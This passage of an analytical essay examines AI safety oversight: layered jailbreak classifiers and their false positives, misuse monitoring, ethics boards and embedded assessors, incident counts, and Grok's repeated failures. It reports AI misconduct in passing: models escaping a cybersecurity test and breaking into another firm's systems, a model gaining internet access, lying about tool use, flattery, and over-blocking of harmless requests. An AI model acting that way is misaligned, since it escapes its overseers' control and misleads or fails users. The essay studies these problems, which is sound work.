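Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, but only because they could not follow complicated jailbreaks and gave muddled answers. Models lose this accidental protection as they become more capable, so it is impressive that newer models did better overall.

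Still, the 11 methods were already public, and developers may have trained the newer models on them. The falling success rates show that defences against known methods have held up and perhaps extended to similar ones, but they don't measure how well the same models would resist a new method. The GPT and Llama models also come from only two of many developers, and the results for DeepSeek suggest that progress is uneven.

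### What broader repairs cost

Repairs seem to generalise best when they target a family of methods or the dangerous content itself. *Rapid Response* is an example of the first approach, and Grok's improvement in biology may be one of the second. Timm and colleagues recommend combining safeguards that draw on different information, including the request, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and its answer. A jailbreak that hides the purpose of a request may still produce an answer that a separate filter flags as dangerous.

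Combining safeguards can be very effective if they make different mistakes. If three classifiers each miss 10% of jailbreaks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of jailbreaks get past all three. But if each classifier also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, together they could block nearly 0.3%. Classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same jailbreaks, so the benefit is smaller than in this example, while users may still face much of this increase in wrongly blocked requests.

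A developer can avoid some false positives by monitoring conversations after the model has answered, instead of blocking more requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what harm it might cause and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Claude has just processed the conversation, so this takes little extra computing.

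On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the others. That error rate would be high for a safeguard that blocks people. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 mistaken ones. The rate is much more tolerable when flags are used to decide what to examine more closely, because a mistaken flag need not interrupt anyone.

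Monitoring can show a developer which jailbreaks people are using, though it doesn't stop the first harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A developer that finds jailbreaks this way can train on the whole family without waiting for a researcher to report them.

Some of the false positives may also be temporary. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it would refine them. In August, it updated the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The update helps users without reducing safety if the classifier has become better at distinguishing dangerous biology from ordinary research. But if Anthropic mainly shrank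 the safety margin, it also gave up some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

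## Can an ethics board or safety committee stop a launch?

Red teams and bounties help managers find out what is wrong with a product, but the managers still decide whether to launch it. A company can give some influence over that decision to another body, such as an ethics board, safety committee or expert council. The body's name is a poor guide to what it can do.

A board may have any of four powers. If it can only advise, the company asks for its opinion but can ignore it. If it has a right of review, the company must show it each product before launch. A veto lets it delay or stop the launch. If it can publish its findings, doing so can put pressure on the company even without a veto.

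| Body | Members | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | Eight outsiders | Advice |
| Axon's AI ethics board, until 2022 | 11 outsiders | Advice and published reports |
| Joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2021 | People from both companies | Review before release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of its nonprofit parent | Veto |
| OpenAI's expert council, from 2025 | Outside researchers and clinicians | Advice |
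| Embedded assessors, from 2026 | Staff of outside research groups | Publishing, within limits |

A veto is worth little without a right of review, because a board can't stop a launch it hasn't heard about.

### What gives a board influence?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses, among other choices, whether a company should make its board internal or external. Employees on an internal board know how the company works and can get information easily. But senior managers can disband the board when they like, and members who object to a launch may damage their careers.

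An external board's contract with the company can make the board's decisions binding, but the board still can't physically prevent a launch. A company that ignores a binding decision has broken the contract, and the worst legal consequence is having to pay damages.

In 2023, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, so the company can't easily cut its budget after an unwelcome ruling. But the board can't stop Meta from launching a product.

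External boards also depend on the company for information. Managers may leave something out, send it late or bury it in a long document, whether or not they mean to. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members get to know a few trusted employees and check important claims against several sources.

Boards also need to meet often enough. Axon's board had two official meetings a year. OpenAI updated GPT-4o too often for a board on that schedule to discuss each update before launch. Such a board would have needed the right to call extra meetings and someone to tell it when to call them.

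A board can even make a company less careful, because other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch problems. Schuett and colleagues still favour boards as an extra layer of defence, but don't think a board can replace the other layers.

### Google's council and Axon's drones

Google planned to hold four meetings a year of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and publish a report on the discussions. Two of the eight members were controversial, and employees petitioned to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down about a week after announcing it.

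The council didn't last long enough to test whether outside advice can change a launch, but it does show how much depends on the first appointments. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving these to people with enough time and expertise, such as a special committee. They would then let the board choose its later members, so the company can't gradually fill it with allies.

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board for three years. The company paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In June 2022, Axon announced a plan to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project.

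Axon's board probably came closer to stopping a product than Google's ever did, but its members had to resign to do it. Unlike a threat to resign, which may work many times, a mass resignation can work only once. Axon was also reacting to bad publicity in general, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed. Later that year, Axon announced a new council to comment on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens", which seems a narrower job than the old board's.

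### Who approved the Bing test in India?

Axon's board was only advisory. Microsoft and OpenAI went further in 2021, when they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft says that a model reaching certain capability thresholds triggers a review before its first release or before either company builds it into a product, and that the companies used this process for GPT-4.

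But people outside the companies may have used GPT-4 before the board approved it. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Bing's chatbot months before its threatening and lovesick conversations became famous. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot there, or what it might have learned.

Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, without clearance from the joint board and against OpenAI's advice. This account comes from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the India part of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

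This doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 went through the process. The board may have reviewed the model before the main launch, but only after the test in India.

The companies could close this gap by defining a release more strictly. Engineers may call a release to a small share of users a test, but those users are still members of the public. A rule could require approval before the first outsider uses a model, even if the company calls it a test. According to the reports, OpenAI objected to the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, so the companies would also need a way to enforce the rule, such as letting only the board unlock a model for public use.

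Nobody can know whether a review would have prevented Bing's later failure. The board might have approved the chatbot without testing it in very long conversations, as Microsoft's testers apparently did.

### OpenAI's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it. On paper, this power is stronger than any the other boards have.

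OpenAI does not appear to have described a launch that the committee stopped. The committee may never have needed to stop one, or it may have had changes made in private, and it may also have been reluctant to use its power.

OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 that formal authority can be hard to use. They removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. Helen Toner, who had supported the removal, resigned from the board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The dispute was not about a particular launch, but a committee that wanted to block an important product would also have to consider how employees and investors might react.

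The committee also needs to hear bad news. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that their abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms on working with outsiders. This is only their account, but if employees do become more cautious, the committee will have to rely more on what managers choose to report.

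OpenAI's internal safety teams are less secure than a committee of directors. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The expert council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers in October 2025, two months after launching GPT-5 without dedicated tests for emotional reliance. Its members study subjects such as mental health, child development and how people use technology. The council only advises. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

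The advisers have influenced some details. Before OpenAI formally set up the council, it asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their feedback changed the tone of the messages to parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a forthcoming feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, and credited the council with helping on such protections.

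Such advice is useful, but OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT was a better test of what happens when the council opposes something the company wants to launch. In October 2025, Altman raised the idea of allowing erotica, and OpenAI first planned to release the feature at the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

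OpenAI briefed the council in January. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder), the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that chatbot erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

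The figures supported the concern about minors. OpenAI's age-detection system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and around 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that error rate held for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million as adults.

OpenAI has since postponed the feature indefinitely, though The Decoder reports that the company still intended to launch it. The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI had good reason to wait anyway, because the age checks didn't work well enough. If OpenAI later fixed the age checks and released adult mode without doing anything about emotional dependence, that would suggest the council's other objection had little influence.

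The timing also limited what the advisers could achieve. Altman had announced the feature, apparently without telling his staff, about three months before the January briefing. By then, following the council's advice would have meant breaking a promise to users. OpenAI could avoid this by consulting its advisers before it announces a controversial feature.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for another advisory group, a Frontier Risk Council of people who defend computer systems (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). The council would add expertise but would have no power to stop a launch.

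### What stopped work in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI held back work several times over the following months. In August, it delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules.

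OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for Astra because the company concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A threshold has an advantage over a board because managers set it before they know which product it will delay. But OpenAI both wrote this threshold and judged whether Astra had reached it.

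OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed. The company now requires one review before employees can use a new model and another before public release. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

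The review before staff use fills an important gap, because employees may be running an AI agent long before a board would normally discuss its launch. OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation, which argues from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't claim to have reached it.

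Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

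Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) says Amodei's post is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both views could be right, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so a long wait for one model may have little effect on overall progress.

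These were much stronger measures than anything the advisory boards are known to have achieved. But both companies presented them as their own decisions, and it is unclear what part OpenAI's committee played. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop when its leaders want to, and weaker evidence that anyone could make it stop against their wishes.

Leaders may also find it hard to keep holding back launches if their competitors don't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposed common rules for all developers, under which a company that waited for better safeguards would know that its competitors had to meet the same standard.

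### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

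Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for examining how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and can study at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, as well as records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the participants and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

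Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the assessors found a serious problem in an unreleased model, the public could not learn of it from their report in time to object to the launch.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. This may be the most promising part of the arrangement, because it lets assessors who cannot stop a launch themselves inform a committee that can, without relying on managers to pass on their findings.

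Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the people who control them, and to check whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

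Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to what employees have. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

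Better access alone would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### Are boards mostly for show?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company's ethical principles serve mainly as public relations, and the same charge fits a board that the company can ignore. Several of the cases above support it. Axon announced its drones without asking its board, and Microsoft reportedly didn't wait for a board's approval. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, even though it had a committee with the power to delay releases.

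A defender can reply that a board's failures are more visible than its successes. A mass resignation makes the news, but the public usually doesn't hear when a board persuades a company to drop a feature before announcing a product. Schuett and colleagues give one possible example. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although the evidence for this is DeepMind's own account.

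The reply is reasonable, but a company could use it to defend a useless board as easily as a good one. Suppose boards at two companies each review 40 products and object to 12. One company changes ten of the 12 before launch, and the other changes one. If both launch all 40, outsiders see no difference between them.

A record of the boards' work would show the difference. For every product, it would give the date the board first saw it, the company's plan at the time, the board's advice, and what the company then did. The original plan matters because engineers may have intended to make a change anyway. The record would also have to include products that skipped the review, or it would omit cases like the Indian test.

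A board that never objects would be hard to judge, since its members might be timid or the products might be good. Later failures would help show which was true if the company had recorded which products the board approved and what it knew at the time. The company could publish the full record a year late, without technical details, and let an outside auditor check it against internal documents. Transluce has agreed to do something similar on a small scale by reporting what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

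## Have chatbot failures become rarer?

The number of reported AI incidents is rising fast. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Until 2022, the database had recorded fewer than 100 a year. This doesn't show that chatbots fail more often than they used to, because the count also depends on how many people use AI and on what journalists choose to write about.

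### What the databases count

Three often-quoted sources contain only two separate counts, because the AI Index takes its yearly figures from the AI Incident Database.

| Source | What counts as an incident | How it finds incidents | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An AI system caused harm or nearly did | People submit reports and editors review them | 362 for 2025 |
| OECD monitor | An AI system led to actual harm, directly or indirectly | Software collects news stories and language models sort them | 326 a month on average in the half-year to January 2026, with a peak of 435 |
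| AI Index 2026 | As in the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database | 362 for 2025 |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the stricter definition of an incident, which requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes events that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't as hazards. Yet its monitor finds incidents at a rate of about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. The search method evidently affects the count more than the definition does. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system in which two OpenAI models identify incidents, using a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. The AI Incident Database's human editors are slower, and Stanford HAI notes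 that their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

Many of these incidents have little to do with chatbots, but a yearly total counts them the same as those that do. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as an incident a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs, partly because of AI. Another entry from the same week is much closer to a chatbot failure. Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task, although the professor got them back.

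The AI Incident Database has the same problem. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted by theme. The largest group, scams and impersonation, had 27. The group for chatbots and risks such as self-harm, delusion and violence had only 11, although some incidents in other groups also involved chatbots, such as false quotations in court filings. At least eight of those 11 had happened before 2026.

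Atherton, who edits the database, warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. The same batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched older local coverage.

The AI Incident Database's numbering rose from 1361 at the end of January 2026 to 1828 by mid-November. That is 467 additions in under ten months, more than the total for 2025. But the additions include older events, so they don't yet give a count for 2026.

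### How the count can double while chatbots improve

The number of incidents in a database is roughly the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate and the share of failures that people report. In the invented example below, the count doubles in both versions of the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, safer chatbots | Year 2, worse chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
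| Rate of serious failures | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Serious failures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share reported | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Incidents in the database | 50 | 100 | 100 |

In one version, the failure rate halves while use quadruples. In the other, the failure rate doubles, but journalists lose interest and report a smaller share of failures. Someone who sees only the last row can't tell which happened.

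Chatbot failures may have become rarer relative to use. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, so ChatGPT's audience grew much faster than the number of reported incidents. This is weak evidence of a falling rate, because most of the incidents didn't involve ChatGPT and people may report a smaller share of failures once they are used to them.

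The OECD tries to correct for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. On that measure, incidents have become less common. This is better than a raw count, but news about share prices and product launches is a poor measure of how much people use AI. More stories about investment would make AI look safer even if chatbots failed just as often.

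In a survey of business leaders by McKinsey and the AI Index, which doesn't rely on press reports, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers all kinds of AI, not just chatbots. It also doesn't show how much more these organisations were using AI, so the increase may partly reflect greater use.

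If the failure rate halves while use quadruples, twice as many people are harmed. The total matters to hospitals and regulators because they have to deal with every case, but judging whether companies' safety practices work requires the rate.

### Failure rates in real conversations

The most direct measure of chatbot failure is the share of answers in real use that are bad. The few such figures OpenAI has published are mixed. Flattery became much less common with GPT-5, but between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tool use roughly tripled and made-up facts rose by about a fifth.

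These are a company's own figures, and its graders decide what counts as bad. But they are more informative than any incident count because they include failures that nobody complained about. They also suggest that chatbot failures don't follow a single trend, because a developer can greatly reduce one kind while another becomes more common in the same family of models.

### How long does a jailbreak take?

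For deliberate misuse, the best-known trend comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts record how long they need to find universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, using a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

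The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Suppose experts find jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate for each system, and each figure represents one search. Even if two systems were equally secure, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 2% of cases. Under the same assumptions, the data are compatible with a true improvement of anywhere from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold. The institute also chose which two systems to compare.

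Progress has been uneven. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In 2026, FAR.AI also found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

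Davies calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". Attackers also get better, so safeguards can improve even if that time stays the same. As of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, which suggests that strong protection has spread to cybersecurity. But the comparison is loose because the models and requests were different.

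OpenAI reported searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, a widely used AI chip. This figure measures the company's effort, which can increase without making the product safer. The number of jailbreaks found per thousand hours for each successive model would be more useful.

The time needed to jailbreak a chatbot also does not measure failures that happen without a jailbreak. A chatbot that takes experts a month to jailbreak could still encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it.

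### Repeating the same test

Running the same test on successive versions of a product removes the effect of growing use. Anthropic does this with a standard set of safety evaluations, and the results for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, show that a new version isn't always safer than the last. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

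Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons across companies. Stanford HAI checked which standard test results developers had reported for seven leading models. Nearly all the developers reported results on the same tests of general ability, but most results were missing for the nine tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of those nine. The companies also run their own safety tests, but private tests that change from one model to the next can't show a trend.

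Even a public test can mislead if the models in it change. On a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information when they summarise documents, the best models scored between 1.3% and 2.9% in one year and between 1.8% and 5.4% the next. The second list contained different models, including several small ones, so the higher figures don't show that any model became less truthful.

### Three failures at Grok

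Another approach is to follow one company and see whether its repairs prevent the next failure. xAI's Grok had three serious public failures between May 2025 and January 2026.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It also blamed this change for replies that cast doubt on the Holocaust. The company promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts.

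These were sensible remedies for the stated cause. But in July, Grok praised Hitler after an update to other code restored old instructions to its prompt. Either the new review covered only direct edits to the prompt and so did not apply to this update, or it did apply and the reviewers missed the problem or approved it. Although the monitoring team could not have prevented the update, it should have limited the damage, but the faulty instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

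xAI blamed the July failure on the outdated instructions, removed the code that had restored them and said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse. Stanford HAI instead attributes the failure to an update that relaxed Grok's safety filters, and cites critics who thought the harm was a predictable result. The cause matters because removing old code prevents an accident from happening again but doesn't change a company's decision to make its chatbot more provocative.

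The third failure began in late December 2025, when users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and it published the results on X. Booth (2026) reported in TIME an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Elon Musk blamed users who asked for illegal content, and said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. But many of the requests were simple, so hacking could explain only part of the failure at most. In January, X limited the feature to paying users, then said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

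xAI's July promises would not have prevented this, because cleaner instructions for text replies don't stop an image editor from undressing people. The monitoring team promised in May might have shortened the episode. The images appeared publicly in the thousands over two weeks, so people at the company probably noticed them but could not switch the feature off, or their managers chose not to.

The January restriction was also fairly narrow, since a rule about revealing clothing doesn't obviously cover a request to reconstruct a hidden face. Atherton's list includes an entry about such requests, dated 30 January. Grok reportedly generated images when users asked it to "unredact" photographs of children and women from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

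xAI's remedies followed the causes it gave, and each cause was narrower than the weakness it exposed. A broader remedy would have been a set of tests that every change had to pass before reaching users, whether it affected the prompt, the surrounding code or a new feature. Tests for antisemitic answers might well have caught the July update, particularly if they included threads that already contained extremist posts. Tests for sexualised pictures of real people would almost certainly have exposed the third problem, though someone would still have had to act on the result.

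Three failures at one company don't show how often chatbots fail. Grok also answers people in public on X, where anyone can see a bad reply, while most people talk to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in private. Some of the difference between Grok's reputation and theirs may exist because its bad replies are easier to see.

### Has any type of failure gone away?

ChatGPT's extreme flattery of April 2025 may be an example of a failure that has become rarer. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn another update for the same reason. Unlike xAI, it did more than reverse the change that caused the problem. It also built a measure of flattery and trained later models to score low on it. Such a measure can catch flattery whatever the cause, including a new combination of changes.

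The evidence is still thin. Milder flattery rarely makes the news, and OpenAI's recent system cards no longer give a separate score for it. GPT-5.4 also sometimes encouraged emotional reliance, a closely related problem. OpenAI seems to have prevented a repeat of the dramatic flattery episode, but the tendency to please people may persist in other forms.

Whether a failure has returned also depends on how one describes it. In 2016, Tay learned to repeat Nazi slogans from strangers who talked to it. None of the later cases discussed here involved a chatbot learning from strangers as it talked to them, but Grok praised Hitler nine years after Tay did. A company will prefer to describe the failure by its mechanism, because it can remove the mechanism and declare the problem solved, while the public mostly cares about what the chatbot says.

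### An older test with a comparison group

It is hard to know what would have happened to any of these products without the repairs. A 2019 study of face analysis came closer to answering that question than most later work on chatbots.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers named the companies in the published results.

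Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
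| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal and ended up ahead of the two that had not been named. They probably also improved more than those two, but the study, which people often cite as proof of this, didn't measure it directly, because Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once. Amazon might have started with a 50% error rate and improved too. That is less likely because Amazon's error rate in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Megvii before the audit, which suggests it had made little progress.

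The companies also weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and those named in the first audit knew which kinds of faces a repeat test would include. They may have improved more on those kinds of faces than on faces in general. Even then, the result would show that a public, repeatable test can get companies to fix the problems it measures.

Chatbots are harder to audit this way because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply is too flattering. With image software, labelling a woman as a man is a clear error, and the researchers could run the same pictures through each product again. But the basic design would still work for chatbots. Auditors could test ten products for several kinds of failure, publish the names of five and repeat the test on all ten a year later. Choosing the five at random would avoid the main weakness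 of the 2019 study.

### What can one infer without a control group?

A failure may become less common after a repair because the repair worked, because users changed what they ask, or because the company switched to a better model. The repair is more likely to be the cause if the behaviour it targeted improves and similar behaviour doesn't.

Jailbreaks provide some evidence that companies' own efforts have made a difference. Companput extra effort into blocking help with biological weapons, and jailbreaks on that subject have become the slowest to find. The same models are much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, so general progress in AI can't explain the whole difference. The UK AI Security Institute also found that a model's ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack among the models in a public contest. The institute attributes the progress mostly to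 the effort companies put into safeguards.

Biology may also be an easier subject to defend because, as the institute points out, a safeguard can block more aggressively when few people have a harmless reason to ask. The comparison shows that effort can improve safeguards, but the same effort would probably work less well on subjects such as hacking or emotional dependence.

Developers often have a proper control group because some users keep the old version during an A/B test. OpenAI's figures for the fall in flattery came from such a test. If companies routinely published the rate of serious failures in both groups, outsiders could see which updates made those failures more or less common.

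### What data would settle the question?

The most useful missing figure is the number of conversations each version of a chatbot had, ideally with separate counts for those involving minors or subjects such as health. Dividing incidents by conversations would give at least a rough incident rate. Companies already have these numbers and could round them to protect commercial secrets.

A random sample of real conversations would be better still, because it wouldn't depend on anyone reporting a failure, but it would have to be large. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and a repair halves that rate, an auditor would need about 470,000 conversations from each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical confidence. That is too many for people to read, but AI graders could screen them and flag possible failures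 for people to check. The human check is essential because, when failures are this rare, most of the flags could be mistakes.

Companies and databases would also have to agree on what they are counting. A near miss is currently an incident in one database and a hazard in the other. Automated sorting could make the labels more consistent, but only if its labels match those of careful human readers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to check this. Shared definitions would matter most for failures like flattery, which each company now defines for itself.

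Time to repair is easier to measure, but it should be reported as two periods, one ending when users are no longer exposed to the failure and the other when the company has fixed the cause. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature but took another six months to bring it back. A company judged only by the first period could look good by switching features off and never repairing them. Both periods should start with the first failure in the company's records, because starting when managers learned of the problem would make a company that ignored complaints look faster than one that listened to them.

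To measure recurrence, a database would have to link each new failure to earlier ones from the same company, by behaviour and by cause. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 would count as a recurrence on both grounds, since Grok had cast doubt on the Holocaust two months earlier and faulty prompt instructions were involved both times. The sexualised images would count as a new type of failure. If Grok produced them again after the January restrictions, the database would count that as a failure of the restrictions, even if xAI gave a different explanation.

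## What makes a company keep its promises when attention fades?

Within a week of pausing Gemini's pictures of people, Google promised better launch processes. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy within a week of starting to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Such promises take months to carry out, and by then most journalists and users have moved on. Whether a company keeps them depends largely on what it would lose by breaking them.

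### What a company stands to lose

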